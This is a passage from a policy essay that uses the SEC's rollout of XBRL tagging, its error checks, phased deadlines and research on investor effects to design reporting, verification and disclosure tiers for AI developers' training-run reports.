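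The clearest improvement came from automatic checks written by the Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, a private group. Any company could run them free of charge before filing. The first set took effect on 1 January 2016 and covered errors such as impossible negative values and wrong dates. According to XBRL US (2016), the number of errors these checks could detect was 64% lower in the first quarter of 2016 than a year earlier, with falls of 70% at large accelerated filers and 60% at smaller companies.

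XBRL US was reporting on its own project, and the result covers only the errors that the new checks were designed to detect. Those errors fell by nearly two-thirds in one year, after companies had been making the same mistakes since 2009, which suggests that the checks caused most of the fall. Some of it might have happened anyway as companies gained practice. The committee had approved 202 checks by October 2026, according to XBRL US's *SEC Reporting*.

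The SEC could have required checks like these from the beginning, since its staff had identified the main faults within four months of the first deadline. Instead, companies had to learn about them from long reviews, which many small ones probably never read.

Filings still contain tagging errors. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024), which the agency keeps up to date, includes a September 2026 reminder about common errors in tagging real estate. The staff also warned companies about errors in their tagged public float in 2019 and again in July 2025. In one case, described by XBRL US (2025), a company with a float of $78 million had tagged it as $78.

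*The float you can't check*, a blog post by Ideagen, which sells disclosure data, reports that 142 of 5,272 companies with a public float (2.7%) tagged it with a misplaced decimal point or the wrong scale in at least one of two years. Ideagen has a commercial interest in showing that raw filings need cleaning, but the count is plausible. It corrected 83 of the most recent figures, all of them wrong by a factor of roughly a thousand or more, and could find those errors because the results were absurd.

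### What AI developers have disclosed so far

The EU's template for summaries of training data is the closest comparison to the SEC's first deadline. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the five published summaries it found seven months after the duty took effect. Most came from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary that followed the template.

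Five summaries are too few to say much about quality, and the assessors used their own framework. The missing summaries are more informative, because if small teams can fill in the template, the largest companies can too. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models, but OpenAI and Google had both released new models since the duty began. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the companies were taking advantage of the delay before the Commission could enforce the rule later in 2026.

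At first, the SEC was lenient about errors in the files but not about missing files. EDGAR also made it easy to see who had not filed, whereas under the EU's rule someone has to check each developer's website for its summary.

Voluntary disclosure has not made up for this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by university researchers, scores large developers on how much they publish about their models. Its 2025 edition gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the drop in scores may overstate the decline in disclosure. But they found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute, and a training-run report would need the compute figure most.

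California's SB 53 has already led to a dispute about what a company promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

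The allegation has not been proven, and only the state attorney general can take such a case to court. But the dispute shows how hard the law is to enforce when each developer writes its own framework. The SEC could point to a tag's definition, which the company had not written, whereas California's attorney general may have to argue with a company about what it meant by its own words.

A report can also follow the required format and still give the wrong impression. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and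 October 2025. Readers could not have worked this out from the August report alone.

### A figure with no public original

The SEC's staff could see that $78 was wrong because the ordinary version of the same filing gave $78 million. Anyone with an internet connection could have made the same comparison.

If an AI developer reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 9 × 10^25, no published document gives the right number, and outsiders' estimates are too rough to show which number is true.

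Public float is a better parallel to training-run reports than most tagged numbers are, because outsiders cannot fully check it either. Anyone can look up the share price, but the company decides which large shareholders count as insiders. Ideagen points out that auditors do not check this decision and that public share-ownership records use a different definition and date, so nobody outside the company can reconstruct the number.

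A company's decision about which shares count as held by insiders can move it across a legal threshold. The SEC has proposed raising the threshold for large accelerated filers to a float of $2 billion. A company with shares worth $3 billion would be above the threshold if it treated 30% of them as held by insiders, and below it at 40%. Ideagen found 124 companies within 10% of the proposed threshold. These companies would have an incentive to choose their figures with the threshold in mind, though Ideagen doesn't show that any of them did.

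A compute threshold creates the same incentive. Someone outside the company may be able to confirm the chips used and their running time, as with a share price, but the developer decides which work counts as part of the run.

### What software could check on arrival

An agency could still catch many honest mistakes automatically. If the form asks for the inputs to the compute figure as well as the total, software can test whether they fit together:

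| Check | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|
| Each field has a value, or "unknown" with a reason | Missing items |
| The training stages add up to the total | A stage that someone forgot |
| The design formula and the hardware formula roughly agree | Repeated data left out, or recomputation included |
| The chips' implied utilisation is between 10% and 60% | A misplaced decimal point, or the wrong number format |
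| The total is at least as large as that of the model it started from | Earlier training left out |
| Figures for an unchanged model match the last report | An unexplained revision |

The example run of 30,000 chips for 39 days could have performed at most about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. If someone typed 9 × 10^22 instead of 9 × 10^25, the reported figure would be only 0.04% of that maximum, and the form could reject it. An unusual but possible figure, such as the *Thomson* developers' 85% utilisation, should be accepted with a written explanation, as it would be in the bank regulators' system.

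The agency should publish the checks before the first report is due so that developers can run them before filing. Like the SEC, it should not hold up a whole filing because of one faulty part. Software should never reject an incident report, since a badly completed warning is much better than none.

These checks work less well against a developer that wants to mislead. It could understate the number of chips and the amount of training data by the same proportion, and the reported figures would still be consistent with each other. Officials need evidence from another source to catch this.

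### Chip records

Cloud companies keep records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. These records would be useful for checking reports because cloud companies charge by use, so they have no obvious reason to understate it.

In the example, the cloud company's record would show about 28 million chip-hours, which at typical utilisation means between 6.8 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A developer that reported 3 × 10^25 would have to explain why its chips had reached only 13% of their peak speed. A developer that reported 6 × 10^25 would be claiming about 26%, a little low but believable. Checking the record would therefore catch a developer that understated its total by two-thirds, but might miss one that understated it by a third.

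It also doesn't show what the chips were doing. A developer could say that half the hours went on failed experiments or on serving customers, and officials would need the developer's own job logs to check this. Dean and Larsen's proposal for a company-wide database of chip-hours would help, because hours that a company moved out of training would have to appear under some other activity.

Some developers own their chips, so there is no cloud bill to check their reports against. Google, for example, designs its own. Electricity records and chip purchases can still set an upper limit on how much computing such a company could have used for a training run, but this limit is much looser than one based on a cloud bill, because a large data centre may run hundreds of jobs at once.

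### Outside assessors

An assessor who can read the job logs and question the engineers could settle most of these doubts. Illinois will require independent audits of safety practices, but such an audit need not include a recount of compute. METR's work at Anthropic suggests what a good assessor can add. By looking at data that readers of the company's own report did not have, METR reached a different conclusion from the report's.

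Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's, with little chance to check either. A regulator could receive the unredacted version in confidence, so that at least one other party could examine the assessor's reasoning without competitors seeing the evidence.

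Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a company with more to hide might not. A rule would have to give assessors a right to the records they need and prevent the developer from hiring the most agreeable firm. The agency could choose the assessor and bill the developer, much as New York charges large developers for its new office.

Fully recounting every run would be slow and expensive. With at most 15 developers, the agency could instead pick one training stage at random from each company every year and have an assessor examine it thoroughly. If a developer misreported one stage in five each year, its chance of being caught would be 20% in the first year and about 49% over three years. That might be enough to discourage a company from lying, provided the penalty was severe. These checks would not find a run that the developer had left out of its report.

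### Employees and executives

Employees are likely to know about a hidden run, because training a large model involves many engineers and someone has to store and use the finished model. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips, and knows exactly how long a run took, may not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A training-run rule should protect anyone who works on a run or on the report about it.

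The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. Similar awards would achieve little in California, where the maximum fine is $1 million. The largest award would be $300,000, which is less than many engineers at the leading developers earn in a year and too little to justify risking a career.

Requiring executives to sign the reports is a cheaper safeguard. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' reports, with prison as a possible penalty for knowingly certifying a false one. Executives who sign a training-run report should certify that its figures are accurate and its list of models is complete.

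An executive's signature is useful mainly because an executive who is personally at risk will ask the staff how they got the number, and the staff will keep records in case someone asks again. An assessor would later need those records. The signature also makes a lie easier to punish, because the executive can't easily say that the report was somebody else's job.

### A penalty that ends when the report arrives

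A fine is a weak way to make a rich company file on time. California's maximum penalty equals the cost of about 11 hours of the example run, at the $90,000 an hour assumed earlier. The SEC got better results by taking away something companies wanted until they filed.

An AI regulator has no equivalent of Form S-3, but it could withhold permission to release a developer's next model. New York already bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement. A narrower rule would prohibit a developer with an overdue training-run report from releasing a new frontier model until it files. The ban would end on the day of filing, without a hearing.

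Developers would object that the ban is far too harsh a penalty for a late form, and they would be right if the report were only two days late. The rule could start the ban only after a reminder and a further two weeks, and exempt security fixes to existing models. It would also need a hardship exemption like the SEC's for genuine technical problems. With those limits, a developer could avoid the penalty with a few hundred hours of paperwork a year.

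The ban would not affect a company that wanted to use a new model only internally, so fines would still be necessary in that case. Like the loss of Form S-3, the ban would punish a missing report but not a false one. For false reports, the agency should reserve its heaviest penalties for figures the developer knew were wrong.

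## Deciding who reads the reports and in what form

A regulator can collect accurate, timely reports that hardly anyone uses. The SEC hoped tagged data would help small investors in particular. Researchers have tested in some detail whether it did, and the phase-in made their work much easier.

### The phase-in as an experiment

The SEC required about 500 companies to start tagging first and most of the others to start only in 2011, so researchers could compare the two groups over the same months. If every company had started on the same day, researchers could not have separated the effects of the rule from everything else that happened in the markets that year.

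They mostly compared changes rather than levels, which economists call a difference-in-differences design. Suppose trading costs fall by 10% for companies that have started tagging and by 15% for those that have not. If costs would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without tagging, then tagging made the first group's costs fall by about five percentage points less than they would have.

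That assumption is doubtful because the SEC sorted companies by size. The first tagged reports came out in 2009, when markets were recovering from the financial crisis. If the crisis had hit smaller companies' shares harder, trading in them had further to recover, and the difference would look like a harmful effect of tagging. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each company with the most similar one in the other group, and by comparing each share's trading around a report with its trading on ordinary days. But a company worth $50 billion has no close match among companies worth less than $5 billion.

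### Whether investors gained

The SEC's December 2025 report to Congress cites many favourable studies and mentions contrary ones only in a few "but see" references in the footnotes. One contrary study, by Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), compared trading around annual reports before and after the first companies started tagging.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it. Dealers widen it when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. One study found that in the year after the mandate, spreads around annual reports widened for companies that tagged their reports, relative to those that did not. Trades also moved prices more, and trading volume fell, particularly in small trades.

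Their explanation is that the tags mostly helped people who already had the software and skill to use them. A hedge fund that can load a company's figures the minute they appear gains an advantage over a retired investor who reads the report that evening. The results held when the researchers dropped annual reports from the second half of 2008, the worst of the financial crisis, but there were signs that the effects were fading in later years.

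*The Effect of First Wave Mandatory XBRL Reporting* (2012) found contrary evidence in 1,536 annual and quarterly reports from 428 of the first companies to tag. Share prices were less volatile around the tagged reports and reflected information more efficiently, and the benefit was clearest when investors were especially uncertain. A comparison of 326 tagging companies with 326 similar ones that had not started tagging gave the same result.

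These findings can both be true. If professional investors absorb a report faster, the market as a whole can be better informed and the share price settles sooner, which reduces volatility. But dealers may worry more about trading against those professionals, and some people in the market can fall further behind.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, looked at whether tagging helped small professional investors. They used a consulting firm's records of individual institutions' trades from 2007 to 2010, and counted the top quarter of institutions by yearly trading volume as large. After companies started tagging, small institutions increased their trading around annual reports by more than large ones did and reacted faster. Their choice of shares also improved more.

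A small fund has someone who can write a program or notice when a figure has the wrong sign, but it may not have an in-house database like a big bank's. Morgan Stanley, for example, had already built its own system for turning company reports into comparable data. Tags gave small funds some of what the largest investors already had, but private individuals often lacked the skills to use the tags.

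Bhattacharya and colleagues' data also cast some doubt on the 2014 result. Blankespoor, Miller and White could not see who was trading, so they treated small trades as a sign of small investors. By then, institutions were using software to split large orders into many small ones, so a fall in small trades might reflect a change in how institutions traded. The finding of wider spreads does not depend on this assumption.

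But the later study covers only a short period after tagging began. In its main sample, only 13 companies had tagged their annual reports in 2009 and 286 had in 2010, so nearly all the evidence comes from a single year of tagged reports. It also comes only from institutions that traded a given share on more than 15 days a year. The study shows that active small funds gained early on, but not whether their advantage lasted.

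Few investors seem to have used the tags directly in those years. Harris and Morsfield's 2012 review for Columbia Business School surveyed 26 analysts and investors, and only two of them (8%) used XBRL data in their models or analyses. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of any early effect on the market came through a few well-equipped users.

The evidence on Inline XBRL, which put the tags inside the ordinary document, is more encouraging for individuals. According to *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, the American Accounting Association's summary of a 2023 paper, individual investors opened more annual reports and bid-ask spreads narrowed. Prices also drifted 3.5% to 5% less in the 90 days after an annual report, a sign that investors absorbed the news sooner.

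The pandemic crash complicates that result. Large companies had to switch from mid-2019, so many published their first annual reports in the new format early in 2020, just before the crash. Comparing them with smaller companies works only if the crash affected both groups in much the same way, which is hard to believe. Still, the explanation makes sense, because individuals no longer had to find and open a separate file.

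The lesson for an AI rule is to budget for helping people read the reports as well as file them. If the agency publishes only a large data file, the developers' competitors and a few research groups will probably get most of the benefit. Because there would be so few filers, a page that lets anyone compare two models side by side would cost little.

### Whether companies behaved differently

A reporting rule can also benefit the intended readers even if they never read the reports, if companies act differently because someone might look. Researchers could test this at the SEC's second step, when companies moved from block tagging to detailed tagging of footnotes, because the largest companies moved first.

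*The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor 2012, final version 2019) counted the numbers that companies gave in their footnotes. When companies began detailed tagging, they added numbers relative to companies that had not yet reached that step, even though the rule did not require any new ones.

Blankespoor argues that companies expected more people to examine the footnotes and therefore saw more benefit in adding detail to them. Disclosure increased more at complicated companies, such as those in several industries, whose figures had been hardest to analyse. It increased less at companies with many analysts or institutional shareholders, which already had readers who could analyse the text. Accountants may also have noticed gaps when they went through every footnote to tag it, but this explains the smaller increase at closely followed companies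 less well.

The effect might not carry over to AI. A listed company can hope that fuller disclosure will make investors more willing to buy its shares. An AI developer that publishes a worrying result from a weapons test can expect bad publicity and possibly a new law. It may therefore respond to closer attention by disclosing less, so the agency should make the important fields compulsory.

*Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2019) tested whether companies reported their profits more honestly once they had to tag their filings. Profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can shade these to make a year look better or worse. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the part of these adjustments that the business itself does not explain, called "discretionary accruals". These fell after companies started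 tagging, including in comparisons between the three phase-in groups.

The fall was associated with standard tags but not with custom ones, as one would expect if managers behave better when outsiders can easily compare them with their peers. The finding is only suggestive, because companies that use many custom tags may also differ in other ways. Still, it gives an AI agency another reason to question custom items that look unnecessary, since a developer could use them to avoid comparison.

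An agency could not run studies like these on its own rule. If 15 developers all started reporting at once, there would be no control group, and even two groups of seven or eight would be too small to detect any but a very large effect. The agency would learn more by asking readers each year which fields they had used and for what decision.

### What the SEC does with the data

The SEC itself may benefit most reliably from structured filing. Its staff can use the Financial Statement Query Viewer to search tagged numbers and text across many companies and follow changes in a footnote over time. Another program, iView, picks out custom tags and sorts figures by scale.

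In the SEC report's most concrete example, staff use three tags that identify a company's auditor and where the auditor issued its report to help find companies that fall under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act can lead to a ban on trading in a company's shares, so a few short answers on a standard form can help start a serious legal process. Staff also scan investment funds' filings for holdings that may break the rules.

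The staff of FASB, which writes the accounting standards, have also used XBRL data in more than 200 research projects over several years. An AI agency could use old reports when it revises its definitions, because they would show which fields developers had interpreted differently.

The SEC's staff wrote this account of their own program, and most of it describes uses rather than results. It includes no estimate of how many problems they would have missed without tags. But a regulator's job requires it to compare companies every year, whereas an investor can buy the data elsewhere. There would be no such market for AI developers' reports, at least at first, so the agency should design the form mainly for its own staff and treat other uses as a bonus.

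### Whether AI makes tags unnecessary

The SEC chose XBRL when software could not reliably read a financial statement. AI models can now read one in seconds, and some companies wonder why they still have to tag theirs.

Advisers to FASB debated XBRL's cost and value at a meeting of the Financial Accounting Standards Advisory Council on 10 March 2026, as Lugo reported in *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value*. Joe Holmes, the chief accounting officer of Thermo Fisher Scientific, expected XBRL to become "old tech" eventually and its cost to exceed its value. Yin Luo of Wolfe Research replied that tags let users retrieve an exact figure, whereas AI has to interpret a passage, and that investors wanted more uniform tagging. FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said a large investment firm had shown him an internal tool that compiles financial data without XBRL.

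Both sides were arguing partly from interest, since companies pay for tagging and investors do not. A test on 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 offers better evidence. Markelevich (2025), one of the researchers, describes how they asked a language model for 26 accounting figures and gave it each report as plain text, as HTML or as XBRL data. These were the error rates:

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
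|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the main statements | 17.0% | 14.7% | 9.5% |
| Figures in the footnotes | 29.2% | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| All figures | 18.2% | 15.8% | 9.2% |
| Errors of scale, as a share of all answers | 8.2% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The totals come from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. The model rarely invented a number when it was given the filing. More often, it took a number from the wrong line or read a figure in thousands as dollars.

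XBRL tagging reduced the total error rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with HTML, and 5.7 of those points came from fewer mistakes of scale. The SEC's format avoids these mistakes because companies enter amounts in full. Requiring companies to write out every number with its unit might achieve much of this benefit without tags, although the footnote figures suggest that tags also help a model find the right number in a long text.

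The error rates are probably out of date, since AI models have improved a great deal and the best ones would presumably do better now. But when the researchers tested a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. This doesn't show that models have stopped improving, but it is a reason to test each new model before relying on it.

Tags don't remove every ambiguity. A writer for XBRL International asked a language model the same question about companies' revenue five times and got five different answers. The model had access to tagged data, but the question didn't specify which of several revenue tags to use. A conventional program that looks up one named tag would have given the same answer each time.

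Tags and language models work best together. According to *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026), tagged values can diverge from the filing itself when companies use custom tags or match items to the standard list differently, and language models can recover the information from the surrounding text and tables. Tags can also help test AI models. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) used companies' own tags to grade ten small models on 1,000 questions about recent filings.

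Nandula required each model to give the page and an exact quotation containing the number, so that software could check its evidence. The best model got 84.5% right. But depending on the model, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong and still passed every check. The quotation was real and contained the number, but the model had misread what the number meant. Of these errors, 57% involved scale or units. Making the models try again after a failed check did not reduce these errors.

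### Fields for numbers and AI for prose

A compute report is even more prone to errors of scale than a financial statement, because developers might give compute in FLOP, chip-hours or thousands of chip-hours. An error of a factor of 1,000 could make a model well below California's threshold appear far above it, or the reverse. A field that accepts only FLOP would prevent this at almost no cost.

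Fields also make it clear who is responsible for a number. If a developer enters 9 × 10^25 in a field and signs the form, the figure is the developer's statement, and the agency can penalise the developer if it is false. If the agency's software extracts the figure from a paragraph, the developer can say that the software extracted it incorrectly. The developer could say this even if AI models made no reading errors, because the paragraph itself might be unclear.

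The case for structured fields is much weaker for safety arguments. An official can ask an AI model to find every passage in 15 developers' reports about employees who might misuse a system, and then read them. Fixed headings would help, but tagging dozens of separate fragments of prose probably isn't worth the effort. The SEC was right to require far less tagging of text than of numbers, and the case for that choice is stronger now that AI models can search text.

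Using AI to read AI developers' reports creates a conflict of interest, because the most capable reader may be a model made by the company under review or by its closest competitor. Sending a confidential report to either company's servers would also defeat the purpose of keeping it confidential. The ten models in Nandula's test each ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the agency could use an open model on its own machines for simple searches. With an error rate like the one above, a person would have to check any important results.

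### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

The SEC never had to decide who could read the tagged data, because the ordinary filing was already public. A rule on AI training runs would have to specify who can read each field, and an episode from November 2026 shows how hard that can be.

Anthropic gave METR far more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than any current law requires. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, unreleased models' scores, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. A detailed training-run report would include several of the same items.

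METR could publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, but not most of the best evidence behind it. Anthropic had redacted that evidence to avoid helping its competitors speed up. Mowshowitz noted that the public version also lacked an analysis of what might slow progress.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A competitor that knew which stage of training had produced the largest gains would know where to direct its own computing power. Publishing the evidence of a dangerous race could therefore speed up progress everywhere, which is the outcome METR worries about.

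But secrecy also kept other experts from examining the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. Other experts might have read it differently. The public also can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a training method or just saves the company some embarrassment.

Anthropic's August risk report is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR saw. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

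The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public wording sounds like a firm limit, although the company had doubts. Learning that Anthropic was unsure would not help a competitor train a better model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

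A rule could allow developers to withhold evidence from the public version of a report but require that version to state the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty, as the confidential version. An official with both versions could check this in an afternoon.

Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where marked, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might cause harm on purpose, and evidence on that question probably has less commercial value than evidence on how to improve models faster.

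The pilot's terms are worth copying. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary. In the November assessment, METR also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so that readers could at least see how much they were taking on trust.

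### Who should see which fields

METR has favoured mandatory reporting since at least March 2025, when it advised the US government to prepare for a possible requirement to report training runs above some scale. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR published a note that June proposing that information be shared in tiers, with some of it going only to the government, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR also warned in the note that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks.

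A developer is most likely to avoid running a test when a bad result would become public immediately. Confidential filing reduces the incentive to skip tests but doesn't remove it, because the regulator may still act on the result. The rule should therefore require every developer above the threshold to run certain tests.

A workable division might look like this:

| Information | Public version | Regulator's version | Kept by the developer for assessors to inspect |
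|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, dates and signing executive | In full | In full | Nothing further |
| Total training compute | A band, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Exact figure and counting rule | Job logs |
| Compute by stage, synthetic data, abandoned versions | Nothing at first | Figures | Reasons a version failed |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Names of tests, conclusions, role of outsiders | Scores and conditions | Answers that could help an attacker |
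| Protection of the weights | General description | Main measures and known gaps | Detailed settings |
| Unreleased models in internal use | Number of models, after a delay | Names, dates, uses and share of computing | Usage logs |
| Speed-up of research by AI | Estimate and range | Main evidence | Raw measurements |
| Incidents | Category, then details once it is safe | Full report | Logs |
| Overall judgment of risk | Conclusion, uncertainty and main counterarguments | Complete argument | Supporting documents |

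The public column should be enough for a customer choosing a model, a journalist checking a company's promises or a legislator considering whether a threshold still makes sense. The compute band would be more precise than what these readers have now. Epoch AI's most reliable estimates each span a ninefold range, and the band in the table is about a third as wide. Anthropic has since said publicly that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that developers can accept such disclosures.

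A competitor could learn something from a band, because a strong model in a low band must have used efficient methods. But it can learn most of that by using the model. The exact figures and the breakdown by stage are more sensitive, so the agency could wait two years to publish them. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the run two years later with about a thirty-sixth of the compute, so the original methods would be much less useful to competitors.

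Confidential filing carries its own risks, because a regulator that holds the training details and security gaps of every leading developer becomes an obvious target for spies. Outside assessors are targets too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. These risks are the main reason for the last column. Officials rarely need their own copy of a job log if an assessor can read it at the developer's office.

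The other risk is that a regulator reads an alarming report and does nothing, and nobody else finds out. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see METR's full report and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Giving the relevant committees a standing right to read the confidential versions would be quicker and less dramatic than a subpoena. The agency should also have to publish a short yearly account of what it learned from the reports and how it responded, without naming companies where that would reveal a secret.

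## Making sure the later phases happen

When the SEC adopted its rule, it set a starting date for each of the three groups of companies. An advisory committee had recommended applying the rule only to the two groups of larger companies and deciding about the rest later. The third group included about 85% of companies, so leaving it out would have limited the SEC's data to the largest ones.

### The committee's plan

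Cox created the Advisory Committee on Improvements to Financial Reporting (CIFiR) in 2007. The committee gave the SEC 25 recommendations on 1 August 2008, while the SEC was still considering comments on its own proposal (SEC, 2008).

CIFiR wanted three things in place before any company had to submit tagged data: a tested list of tags, a filing system that could accept them, and software that could turn the tagged data into an accurate version for people to read. The 500 largest American companies would then tag their main statements and their footnote blocks. The other large accelerated filers would follow a year later. The SEC would wait until after that to consider whether and when to include the remaining companies. The committee also wanted companies to "furnish" the data at first, which carries less liability than "filing" it.

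The SEC replied that all three conditions were close enough to being met, though it admitted that companies had little experience of tagging footnotes. It fixed the third date mainly because it expected a firm schedule to encourage suppliers to build cheap tools for small companies. A supplier in 2009 could count on all 10,200 customers under the SEC's plan, but on only about 1,500 under CIFiR's, with the other 8,700 uncertain. The SEC also promised to monitor the first two groups and reconsider the timetable if necessary.

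Both plans therefore let the SEC change its mind, but they differed in what would happen if it did nothing. Under CIFiR's plan, small companies would have stayed out until the commissioners voted to include them, whereas under the SEC's they would come in unless the commissioners voted to stop it.

This probably mattered a great deal. Cox left the SEC in January 2009, and in 2010 Congress required the agency to write dozens of new rules in response to the financial crisis. A proposal to impose a new cost on 8,700 small companies would have had to compete with those rules without its main champion.

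The third group started in June 2011, except for foreign companies that used international accounting standards. They had to wait for the SEC to approve a list of tags, which it did only in March 2017. The deadline applied only to the companies, so nothing forced the SEC to finish the list on time. An AI rule could deal with this by having developers answer an item in plain text if the agency has not defined its field by the due date.

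### Attempts to exempt small companies

Members of the House of Representatives tried to undo much of the third phase in three successive Congresses. Morrison & Foerster, EisnerAmper (2015) and LegiScan's *Votes* recorded the House votes on the first three bills below:

| Bill | Vote in the full House | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5405 (2014) | Passed, 320 to 102 | Died in a Senate committee |
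| H.R. 37 (2015) | Passed, 271 to 154 | Went to a Senate committee and lapsed |
| H.R. 1675 (2016) | Passed, 265 to 159 | Died in a Senate committee |
| H.R. 5054 (2018) | None | Lapsed on the House calendar |

H.R. 37 had failed a week before it passed, when its supporters used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (XBRL US, *Bill narrowly rejected in suspension vote on second day of 114th Congress*, 2015). The last bill reached the calendar on 21 December 2018 (LegiScan, *US HB5054*), less than two weeks before that Congress ended.

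The House Financial Services Committee's *Small Company Disclosure Simplification Act* (2016) sets out the terms of the exemption that became part of H.R. 1675. Companies with annual revenue below $250 million and "emerging growth companies", a class of newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion, could stop tagging for up to five years. If the SEC found that the benefits of tagging to smaller companies outweighed the costs, the exemption would end two years later.

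The committee's best witness was an executive of PTC Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that spent over $50,000 a year on XBRL. He said that when he asked analysts and large investors who followed the company whether they valued the data, they didn't know what XBRL was. The committee also cited the Columbia University survey with 26 respondents, in which fewer than 10% of investors used the data.

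Opponents replied that PTC's costs were unusual. In the debate on H.R. 1675 (*Encouraging Employee Ownership Act of 2015*, Congressional Record, 2016), Keith Ellison, a Democrat, cited the accountants' finding that smaller companies paid about $10,000 a year. Carolyn Maloney, another Democrat, argued that the exemption would hurt the companies it was meant to help. An investor who downloads figures for a whole industry will not see a company that has no tagged data, and may never open its report.

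The two sides also disagreed about how much data the public would lose. Maloney said the exemption covered about 60% of public companies. Robert Hurt, the Republican who wrote the exemption, said these companies made up less than 7% of the market's value. Both figures may be right, but Hurt's is less reassuring than it sounds, because small companies were also the ones that commercial data vendors covered least.

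Jeb Hensarling, the committee's chairman, said the market should decide, since companies would keep tagging if their investors demanded it. The SEC's experience lends this little support. Its old voluntary program stayed open to investment funds after other companies had to file, and received no submissions from 2011 to 2017, according to the SEC. Funds differ from small companies, but the first voluntary program had attracted few companies of any kind.

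Darrell Issa, a Republican who had served on the boards of public companies, proposed a compromise that would exempt only companies that had not yet started tagging their filings. Companies that had started already had the software and had paid to learn how to use it, so letting them stop would save much less than letting a new company wait.

Support for the exemption weakened. The committee approved it by 51 votes to 5 in the 2013–14 Congress and by 44 to 11 in 2015. The vote was 32 to 23 in 2018, according to the House Financial Services Committee. Falling costs may have contributed to the decline. So may the SEC's plan to combine the tagged and ordinary versions in one document, which the bill's opponents on the committee cited in 2016.

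These votes are also the best evidence that CIFiR's plan would have left small companies out. In 2014, more than three-quarters of the House members who voted supported a bill with an exemption. The bill failed because changing the existing rule also required the Senate's approval. If the rule had not yet covered small companies, its opponents would only have had to persuade the SEC not to act.

### New formats and new doubts

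The SEC used the same method when it introduced Inline XBRL. Its 2018 rule set three dates at once: mid-June 2019 for large accelerated filers, 2020 for accelerated filers and 2021 for everyone else. The evidence beforehand was again thin. SEC staff compared 25 filings by voluntary adopters with the same companies' previous filings and found one new number with the wrong sign, which the company later corrected. But most volunteers already used software that produced both versions from one source, so the switch was easier for them than it would be for others. All three groups nevertheless switched on schedule.

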